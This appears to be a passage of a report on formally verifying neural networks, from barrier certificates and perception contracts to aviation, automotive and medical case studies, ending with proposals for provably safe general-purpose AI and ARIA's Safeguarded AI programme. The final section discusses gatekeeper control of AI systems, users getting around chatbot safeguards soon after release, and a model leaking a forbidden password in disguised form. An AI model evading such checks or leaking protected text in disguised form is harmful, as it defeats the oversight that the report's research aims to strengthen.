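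Such a function is called a barrier function. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) distinguishes it from a Lyapunov function, which certifies that a system is stable. Researchers can find both by hand for simple systems, but for harder ones they train a network to serve as the certificate.

Training alone doesn't guarantee a valid certificate. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) penalises violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states, but violations can remain between the samples, so a separate verification step has to follow. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trains the controller and the barrier function together and includes verification in the process. In the general scheme, a verifier searches for a state that violates a condition, training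 continues with that state included, and the two steps repeat until the verifier finds no more violations. This search is an ordinary verification query if the equations of motion are simple enough to include in the network.

However, the input set is much larger than in a robustness query, because the conditions must hold throughout the state space, or at least the region in which the system operates. If a verifier has to divide each dimension into ten parts, two dimensions give 100 boxes, six give a million, and the quadrotor's twelve give a trillion. The certificates in the competition are correspondingly small. Kaulen and colleagues report that those in the cersyve benchmark, which are for control systems, have two to six inputs and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes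 high-dimensional problems as a remaining challenge.

### When the state comes from a camera

The controllers in these proofs receive positions and speeds as numbers. If the system relies on a camera, a perception network first has to estimate the position from an image, and a proof about the whole loop needs a description of every image the camera might take. The image generator for the taxiing aircraft is one attempt at such a description.

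Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the system into the perception network and everything else. An engineer proves that the rest of the system is safe if the perception error stays within a bound. The engineer must also verify separately that the network stays within that bound. Researchers call such a bound a perception contract, a term that Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra used in the title of a 2023 paper.

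The proof about the cross-wind already has this form. If a camera and a perception network replace the position sensor, the contract is that their estimate is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres while the car is on the road. The proof in Agda stays the same. The calculation behind it also shows how much error the system could tolerate with a better controller. Let δ be the controller's largest deviation from y − 2x, which was 1.25, and let r be the largest perception error. The car stays on the road if

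1 + δ + 3r ≤ 3

Reducing δ to 0.5 would allow r to rise from 0.25 to 0.5 metres, if the verifier can prove the controller's property over the slightly wider range of readings. An engineer can therefore choose between improving the camera and improving the controller.

The contract compares an estimate with the true position, which testers can measure with other instruments, so it needs no definition of a road in terms of pixels. But proving that the contract holds for every image would again require a description of all the images, so it has to be checked by measurement instead. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision because the field lacks clear correctness criteria, and they regard statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors as complementary to their work.

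Suppose testers take n independent photographs under the conditions in which the car will drive, and the estimate is within the bound every time. If the true rate of violations were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 photographs, the limit is 3 in 10,000. A car that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so this limit allows about 11 violations an hour. To show with the same confidence that the average is at most one violation per 1,000 hours, the testers would need about 108 million photographs without a violation.

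A violation means that the proof no longer applies. It may not cause an accident, because the proof assumes the worst combination of wind and errors. But the calculation depends on the photographs being independent and typical. Ten thousand frames from one sunny drive don't meet either condition, and they give no information about snow.

Contracts for stop signs are harder to write because the perception network either detects a sign or misses it, so a contract can't just limit the size of an error. It could instead require the network to detect every sign in at least one of five consecutive pictures, early enough for the car to stop. If the network missed 1% of signs in each picture and the misses were independent, it would miss a sign in all five only once in ten billion times. But a branch that hides the sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next four, so testers have to measure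 the miss rate over whole approaches to a sign instead of calculating it from single pictures.

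## Use in aviation, road vehicles and medicine

If missing specifications were the main obstacle to using verification, engineers would already verify networks wherever requirements are easy to write as queries. Aviation is the best field in which to check this, because aircraft makers must justify safety-critical software to a regulator and some have published their attempts to do so for neural networks.

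### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. They tested formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace a part.

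Collins also contributed three such networks to the annual verification competition. Each receives measurements from several sensors at successive moments, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and returns an estimate of the remaining life. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property:

| Property | Inputs that the query covers | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% around a test point | The estimate stays stable |
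| Monotonicity | Inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20% from a test point | The estimate doesn't move the wrong way |
| If-then | Inputs lie in given ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

Monotonicity normally compares two runs of a network, which the older query format doesn't allow. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced global properties with local ones at the points of the test dataset. At a test point x₀, the estimate f(x₀) is a known number. If more vibration means more wear, a local version of monotonicity is then an ordinary query:

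for all x with up to 20% more vibration than x₀, f(x) ≤ f(x₀)

This local property is weaker than the global one. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at x₀, 60 hours with 5% more vibration and 90 hours with 10% more. Both new estimates are below 100, so they satisfy the query, even though the estimate rises by 30 hours as the vibration increases from 5% to 10% above its original level. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global ones.

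The engineers checked the local properties by combining bounds on the network's output with simulations that search for counterexamples. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the joint study, presents the demonstration as concrete evidence that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA also concluded that the tools need further development, especially for models with many inputs. The engineers had already written the properties, so missing specifications can't explain the tools' limitations.

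However, these properties cover only part of what a maintenance crew wants. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, call stability and monotonicity non-functional requirements. The network's function is to estimate the bearing's remaining life accurately, and nobody has an exact formula for calculating that life from sensor readings. A network that output "500 hours" for every bearing would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never move in the wrong direction. It would fail only an if-then property whose expected range excluded 500. Developers must therefore still measure accuracy on bearings whose actual life they know.

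### A classifier for objects on the runway

Airbus wants to help pilots notice people and vehicles while taxiing, which is a harder problem. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied one of its prototypes in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and sorts greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The images come from an Airbus project that recorded video on 400 flights.

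The researchers used the verifier Marabou to check whether the label stays the same under three kinds of change. Noise changes each pixel independently, brightness adds the same number to every pixel, and contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed mean value by the same factor. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results for images that the network classified correctly:

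| Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast factor, 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring because better cameras and filters can reduce some noise, whereas nobody can control the weather or the time of day. But a noise limit of 0.1 also permits every brightness change of up to 0.1, so the network could not have done better on noise than on brightness at the same limit. Noise queries vary 1,024 numbers instead of one, which helps explain why so many of them stayed undecided.

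The brightness property also differs from how a camera behaves. As the researchers define it, adding 0.5 to a pixel of 0.8 gives 1.3, but a camera can't record more than its maximum of 1. The query therefore covers images that no camera produces and leaves out the overexposed photograph, in which that pixel would be 1.

The computation was slow even for such small images. Elboher and colleagues allowed up to 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image, and 48 images still exceeded the time limit in the brightness and noise tests. A proof for one noise limit also holds for every smaller limit, and a counterexample for one limit also applies to every larger one, so they could deduce 59% of the brightness and noise results without running the verifier.

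None of these queries expresses the requirement that the system warn the pilot about a person on the runway. The researchers cropped each image around an object, so another program would have to find the object first. The network also misclassified 197 of the 1,342 test images, which the researchers excluded from the verification. Airbus doesn't intend to use this network in a product, but such analyses partly support its work on more robust networks.

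### What aviation rules ask for

Developers of conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) explains that neither method works well for a neural network, because a single weight doesn't correspond to any requirement and a few tests can exercise the whole network without revealing unintended behaviour. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, likewise considers requirement-driven certification unsuitable for systems built from data.

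EASA's alternative is learning assurance, a set of objectives for the data, the training and the trained model. EASA set them out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance and covers systems that assist people or work with them. A draft of Issue 3 was open for comments by June 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a presentation from a project on safety-critical software.

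The guidance allows formal methods as one way to meet some objectives. Elboher and colleagues report in the runway study that EASA considers verification a likely means of compliance but finds current techniques limited in scale and expressiveness. The Collins study was meant to strengthen the case for formal methods. Cofer, who works at Collins, says the study's goals included influencing certification and positioning the company as a technology leader, so its favourable conclusions don't come from a neutral evaluator.

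EASA also planned to use the study in a larger research project on approving machine learning, launched in May 2022. EASA says the project covers representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists three test cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and visual inspection for maintenance. Of these, only collision avoidance has inputs for which an engineer can easily write ranges. The project's results feed into EASA's work on formal rules.

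Manufacturers and regulators are also working on an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. Formal methods are one of its topics, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) includes a video about them. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the process, developers have to show three things about a trained model:

- **Generalisation:** it responds properly to permitted inputs that lie between the training examples.
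- **Stability:** small disturbances around training examples don't cause large changes in the output.
- **Robustness:** it responds properly near the boundary of the permitted conditions.

These terms can mislead readers used to verification papers, because a proof of local robustness is evidence of what Cofer calls stability. To prove what he calls robustness, a verifier would need the boundary of the permitted conditions expressed in terms of the network's inputs. An altitude limit is a number, but nobody has a formula for a limit on fog in a camera image.

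Cofer suggests starting with two kinds of network. If a failure would have only minor consequences, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical functions, they could use networks that take a few sensor readings as inputs, each with a known range. They could justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing, so a formal proof is optional even for the networks that suit it best. Cofer excludes image inputs from this second group and expects that complex networks can't yet meet the objectives.

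### Conditions of use as a specification

The permitted conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. For a runway classifier, the ODD might be "paved airports, by day or night, with visibility above 500 metres and no snow". This specification serves the same purpose as the input condition P in a query, but it is written in words, and engineers can use it without translating it into pixels. They can use a clock, a weather station and a map to check whether a photograph was taken at night, in fog or at a particular airport.

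A developer can check a dataset against the ODD as follows:

1. List the conditions that matter, and divide each into levels, such as four bands of visibility.
2. Count the images for each combination of levels.
3. Collect more images where there are too few, or exclude those conditions from the ODD.
4. Measure the network's accuracy separately for each combination.

Six conditions with five levels each already give 15,625 combinations. A developer could require only that each pair of levels from different conditions occurs together in at least one image, which leaves 375 pairs to cover. But the dataset could then miss a problem that appears only at dusk, in rain and at a particular distance.

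Even full coverage doesn't prove that the network is correct, because it shows only that the dataset has examples of every combination of conditions. A proof would cover every image within each combination. Coverage also depends on the list of conditions. If the list omits reflections from wet tarmac, the dataset could look complete without containing any. Cofer lists the completeness of both the requirements and the data among the unsolved problems. He asks whether developers could measure coverage over scenarios instead of pixels, by describing scenes in a scripting language and rendering labelled images from them.

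The ODD also matters while the system is running. A monitor can flag inputs that look unlike the training data so that a simpler system can take over. But a monitor for images has to detect changed conditions from pixels, and it can make mistakes too.

### Road vehicles

Traffic signs show how much an ODD can matter. One group trained networks on German signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs of shared types. Ladner and colleagues report that the best network was 96.45% accurate on German signs, 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs. The competition's 45 queries about these networks all start from German photographs, so proving every one wouldn't have revealed the difference. If the ODD is limited to German roads, a manufacturer at least knows not to rely on the network elsewhere.

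Road vehicle standards take a similar approach. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a camera works properly but the software misreads a sign. It treats an insufficient specification as one possible cause. Manufacturers look for hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk in the known ones, and test to support the argument that few unknown ones remain.

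ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach and ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions, to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard. A manufacturer has to build a safety argument from requirements, data, tests and monitoring in operation. A verifier's proof can support part of this argument, such as stability under sensor noise, but the part about stop signs still depends largely on data and tests.

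### Medical devices

In medicine, a device's intended use serves the same purpose as the operational design domain (ODD). The intended use states which patients the device is for, what it should detect or treat, and who operates it. In draft guidance from January 2025 on device software that uses artificial intelligence, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing performance on data that represent the intended patients, including relevant subgroups.

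Some medical requirements would make good queries for a verifier. If a network controls an insulin pump and receives the patient's blood glucose as a number, an engineer could require that the network give no insulin when the reading is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. A verifier could check this for all permitted values of the other inputs. The patient's safety would still depend on the glucose sensor being accurate.

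Cancer in an X-ray, like a stop sign in a photo, is hard to define in terms of pixels. Doctors also don't expect a network to find every cancer, so the requirement is usually a rate, such as finding at least 95% of cancers in a given group of patients. The standard verification query can't express a rate, so even with a perfect definition of cancer in terms of pixels, researchers would still have to measure the rate in a study on patients.

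### Explanations for limited use

In *Talking with Verifiers*, their 2026 paper on specifications in ordinary language, Elboher and colleagues claim that the narrow range of supported specifications significantly hinders adoption. They call writing specifications a recurring pain point for practitioners and users, but they didn't survey either group because they considered a large industry user study too expensive. Their claim is plausible, but their experiments tested only the translation of sentences.

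Statements from industry don't settle the question either. Cofer gives two reasons why perception networks are the hardest to verify, "size" and "requirements", without saying which matters more. *Formal Methods in Industry* collects testimonies about formal methods in general from people who use or have used them, and they can't explain why others decided against neural network verifiers. Interviews with engineers who considered a verifier and chose something else would be better evidence, but none of these works includes any.

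The aviation cases help to distinguish problems of scale from missing requirements. The bearing networks had written specifications, but scale was still a problem. Marabou settled all the brightness queries in the table for the runway classifier, but none of them required the network to recognise a person. A faster verifier could have settled the noise queries too, but that requirement would still have been missing. Better tools alone therefore can't remove this obstacle for camera systems.

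Collision avoidance suggests another reason. Cofer reports that engineers used Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the network always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The requirements were easy to state and the verifier found a real problem, so neither specifications nor scale prevented its use.

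Manufacturers often don't need a network for functions with simple inputs. Cofer points out that conventional alternatives exist for these functions, and that networks mainly save memory or computing time. Networks have the greatest advantage in perception, where verification is also hardest. A manufacturer can also limit its reliance on the network. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a separate program checked the network's plan and could switch to a backup planner, even when the engineers had deliberately made the network defective.

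The effort needed to use verifiers probably matters too. Kaulen entered SuperSimple in the 2026 competition partly because leading verifiers are complicated to configure and need a lot of computing power. Developers of Marabou took part in the runway study, so it doesn't show what an ordinary engineering team could achieve. Such a team would also have to convince a regulator that the verifier's results are correct. For this reason, Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that produces proofs.

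Manufacturers have little reason to make this effort without a settled approval route. They can't know how many tests a proof would replace while the guidance is still changing. The US Federal Aviation Administration has chosen to learn from individual applications before it sets broader standards, so the number may differ between projects. However, regulators can't easily accept proofs about perception until someone can say what the proofs should establish.

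The specification gap is therefore probably the main limit on verifying networks that process camera or medical images, and a minor one for collision avoidance. This will be easier to test once EASA has a settled approval route for neural networks. If manufacturers then submit proofs for networks with measured inputs but only test results for camera networks, the size of the camera networks could still be part of the reason. A camera network that is small enough to verify quickly, but for which nobody can write a useful query, would be clearer evidence of the specification gap. Airbus's prototype comes close to this.

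## Proposals to verify general-purpose AI

A runway classifier has one task, so engineers can at least say in words what it should do. General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, answer questions on any subject, write programs and increasingly act without supervision. Some researchers want mathematical guarantees that even these systems won't cause harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group this with several related proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their co-authors include Seshia, who led the 2018 survey of specifications, and Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, so the idea has support from people who know the limits of verifiers well.

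### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a guarantee has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

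An ordinary verification query has no world model, so it can restrict a network's outputs but not what happens afterwards. The closed-loop proofs about cars and aircraft use equations of motion as their world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs to household robots, medical diagnosis and even interventions in the climate.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

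| Part | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | 4: a logical formula in which networks stand for some concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
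| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A specification that uses a trained stop-sign detector is at level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

The world model may be wrong, and they give a simple formula for the effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

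(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has an independent error rate ε of one in 1,000, the probability of no error is 99% over ten steps but 37% over 1,000 steps. The calculation also requires knowing ε, which is hard to measure for situations that have never occurred.

### "Do not help cause serious injury" as a query

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Other software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Write f(x) for the full answer to a prompt x, and suppose that the software always picks the most probable token, so that each prompt has one answer. A first attempt at the query is

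for all prompts x of up to 1,000 tokens, f(x) is not in H

where H is the set of texts that help cause serious injury.

The input set is easier to define than in a query about stop signs, because the requirement applies to every prompt and nobody has to describe what the relevant inputs have in common. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, far too many to test.

If the software picks tokens at random, as chatbots usually do, no model would satisfy the query. The standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could in principle produce any text. The specification therefore has to limit the probability of producing a text in H instead of forbidding such texts.

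The output condition is a bigger problem. No list of texts can correctly define H, because whether a text helps cause an injury depends on who reads it and what they do next. A complete list of stop-sign images would be impractical, but it would be a correct definition. If a mechanic asks where the brake lines run in a certain car, the answer helps them repair it, but somebody else could use that answer to sabotage the car. The prompt and the answer can be the same, token for token, in both cases.

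The specification therefore has to refer to events. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For this requirement, the condition would be

for all prompts x, P(injury if the model answers f(x)) ≤ P(injury if it doesn't answer) + ε

This specification is precise, but verifying it requires a world model that supplies both probabilities. If ε is one in a million and the AI gives a billion answers a day, the specification allows up to 1,000 additional injuries a day. An AI that never answers would also satisfy it, even when somebody asks how to stop severe bleeding.

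Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They agree that a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. As an alternative, they consider forbidding advice that the model itself "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network's internal numbers. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

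### The dispute over world models

The world model for the brake-line question has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model should instead allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check that the specification holds for each one.

Ammann defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without being exact. Verifiers use the same principle when they enclose a ReLU between straight lines.

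This works for temperatures because physics keeps the range of possible values fairly small. For the brake-line question, if the set of possible readers includes a saboteur, the answer fails the specification, as would much other useful information. If the set leaves saboteurs out, the proof doesn't cover sabotage. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, wrote in a comment on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be tight enough to be useful. Another commenter asked for a sketch of such an approximation for human psychology.

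In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal argument, although the assumptions may still be wrong.

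They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome. The system's knowledge could also be spread over its weights in a form that nobody can check.

Some critics object to a stronger claim than the 2024 paper makes. Martinez Suñe, who works on the British programme, points out that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a zero failure rate, because the specification can include probabilities. Ammann likewise argues that the approach is worth serious investment, not that it is certain to succeed. But Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, and current or near-future AI to argue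 that it is necessary. The brake-line question supports this complaint, since success with temperatures or aircraft wouldn't show how to model its readers.

How much of this matters for a proof depends on whether the proof is about a network's weights, the system around the network, or a single output.

### Proofs about the weights

Language models are transformers, which current verifiers can handle only at very small sizes. The vision transformers in the annual verification competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Mistral Large 4, a current language model, has about 1.05 trillion, more than 13 million times as many. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for verifiers. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical.

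Size is an obstacle even when the specification is easy to write. Suppose a company wants a proof that its model never outputs a certain password. The specification doesn't need a world model, because the forbidden texts are exactly those that contain the password. But a verifier would still have to compute useful bounds through about a trillion parameters, and those bounds would have to cover every possible prompt. Even if the proof succeeded, the model could still reveal the password in another form, such as spelled backwards.

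A statistical guarantee is possible for a network of any size. The calculation used for camera photographs also works for randomly chosen prompts, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Much stronger proofs are possible for small networks designed to be easy to check. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues study networks built without training. For each one, a language model read a plain-language specification and wrote a short program that sets every weight. They proved 12 of 15 such networks exactly correct for every input in a stated domain. One checks card numbers and is right for all 10¹⁶ possible strings of 16 digits. The largest detects check on a chessboard and has about 195,000 weights,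 of which only 2,337 are nonzero. One of the 12, a calendar network, first needed a correction because the language model had set a constant to 4 instead of 5, which made every date one weekday off.

These proofs also close the implementation gap if the computer does the network's arithmetic without rounding. The common number format float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly but rounds some larger ones, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The computer never rounds if all weights and inputs are whole numbers or short binary fractions and the sums in each layer, measured in the layer's smallest unit, stay within this limit. The order of the additions then makes no difference, and running the network on every input is a proof. This no longer holds if the hardware switches to a 16-bit format.

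The proofs also show where a network stops working. For example, a network that finds shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for anything longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for 30 new specifications, and certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. The other five calculate taxes and were within 11 cents of the correct amount for every whole-dollar input, but only when run in one fixed way.

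All these specifications are exact rules, such as a checksum or a tax schedule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule used on its own, and that a network makes sense mainly where the hardware or a larger model requires one. Their results fit the stop sign argument that anyone who could write the full specification could also write the program.

### Proofs about the surrounding system

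Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify large language models. They want to restrict what such models can do, roughly as follows:

1. An AI system, which nobody needs to understand, proposes a program or an action, along with a proof that it meets a specification.
2. A small, trusted checker tests the proof. This is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of code can be enough.
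3. Secure hardware carries out only proposals that pass.

However intelligent the AI system is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. Omohundro calls the checker a "gatekeeper".

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs that pass will generally not be neural networks. AI systems would discover useful methods and then turn them into ordinary code. In a small example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automatic method extracted a network's procedure for adding numbers as a Python program, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best, such as recognising objects in photographs.

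The gatekeeper enforces the specification, so the gap between specification and requirement remains. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This is far easier to formalise than "do not help cause serious injury". But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even this specification allows access that the owner wants to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues add that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover.

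The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how a narrower specification can make verification much easier. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that an AI system for biochemical design would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board. The machine then has to prove only that a sequence is on the list, which requires no model of the human body.

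The list of approved sequences is a practical specification, but narrower than the 2023 wording. It makes the board responsible for deciding what is safe, and it blocks every new medicine until the board has approved its sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI system would verify that the risk from any sequence stays below a limit. The list doesn't provide that verification, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to the more ambitious version.

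### Proofs about a single output

When only a single output is checked, the size of the model does not matter. This works best when the output already has a mathematical meaning, as a program does. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates code from C into Rust. Under the specification, both programs must behave the same way, and the Rust program must have no security flaws of certain listed kinds. Much of the specification therefore comes from the C program, so any mistake in that program's behaviour carries over.

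Medical reports are harder because they describe a patient. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, check reports that AI models write about chest X-rays. Each report has a list of findings, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. The method works as follows:

1. A language model turns the findings into a list of true or false statements. Anything that the report doesn't mention counts as false.
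2. The solver Z3 combines these statements with medical rules. A language model drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them.
3. For each diagnosis in the impression, Z3 searches for a case in which the findings and rules are true but the diagnosis is false. If there is none, the diagnosis follows from the findings.

For example, a "blunted costophrenic angle" means the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs looks filled in. Under the rules, this implies fluid around the lung. If the impression leaves out the fluid, the method reports a missed diagnosis. If the impression mentions fluid but the findings contain no sign of it, the method reports an unsupported diagnosis.

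Singh and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of X-rays. With Qwen3-VL-8B, 99.4% of the diagnoses in the impressions followed from the findings, but the impressions included only 87.4% of the diagnoses that the findings implied. On two collections with known diagnoses, the researchers removed all unsupported diagnoses from the reports. This raised the share of reported diagnoses that were correct for every model, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points, but the share of actual diagnoses that the reports included fell by 1.0 to 9.2 points.

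100% of the diagnoses that pass the filter should follow from the findings, but Singh and colleagues report only 93.1% to 97.8%. Either these figures measure something else or some unsupported diagnoses passed the filter.

Z3 gives a deterministic guarantee about the logical statements, but there is only statistical evidence that the translation into those statements is accurate. Experts found no errors in 100 translations, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. Neither step uses the X-ray. If the model reports a blunted angle that isn't there, the method will confirm the diagnosis of fluid, and if the model overlooks a tumour in both parts of the report, the method will find nothing wrong. Singh and colleagues leave it to the radiologist to compare the findings with the image.

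### What Safeguarded AI has built

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, a British government research agency. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann has since taken over. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

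The programme has since dropped much of this plan. Its leaders had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper system, but they explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that they now expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. They moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools and cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

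The main product of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is now meant to be a free toolkit that many AI agents can use to build mathematical models and write proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes it as still under construction. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

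This brings the programme closer to what formal methods already do well, since a program is a mathematical object and a world model for it can often be small. Hatfield-Dodds supports better software security too, but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda in itself. Better security would make it harder for an AI system to break into a computer, but wouldn't affect what a chatbot tells someone about brake lines.

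Ammann expects that even for software, as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Part of the programme therefore aims to help reviewers find hidden assumptions and see concrete cases that a specification allows. For example, a reviewer of the rule about valid credentials might see a login with a stolen password and realise that the rule permits it.
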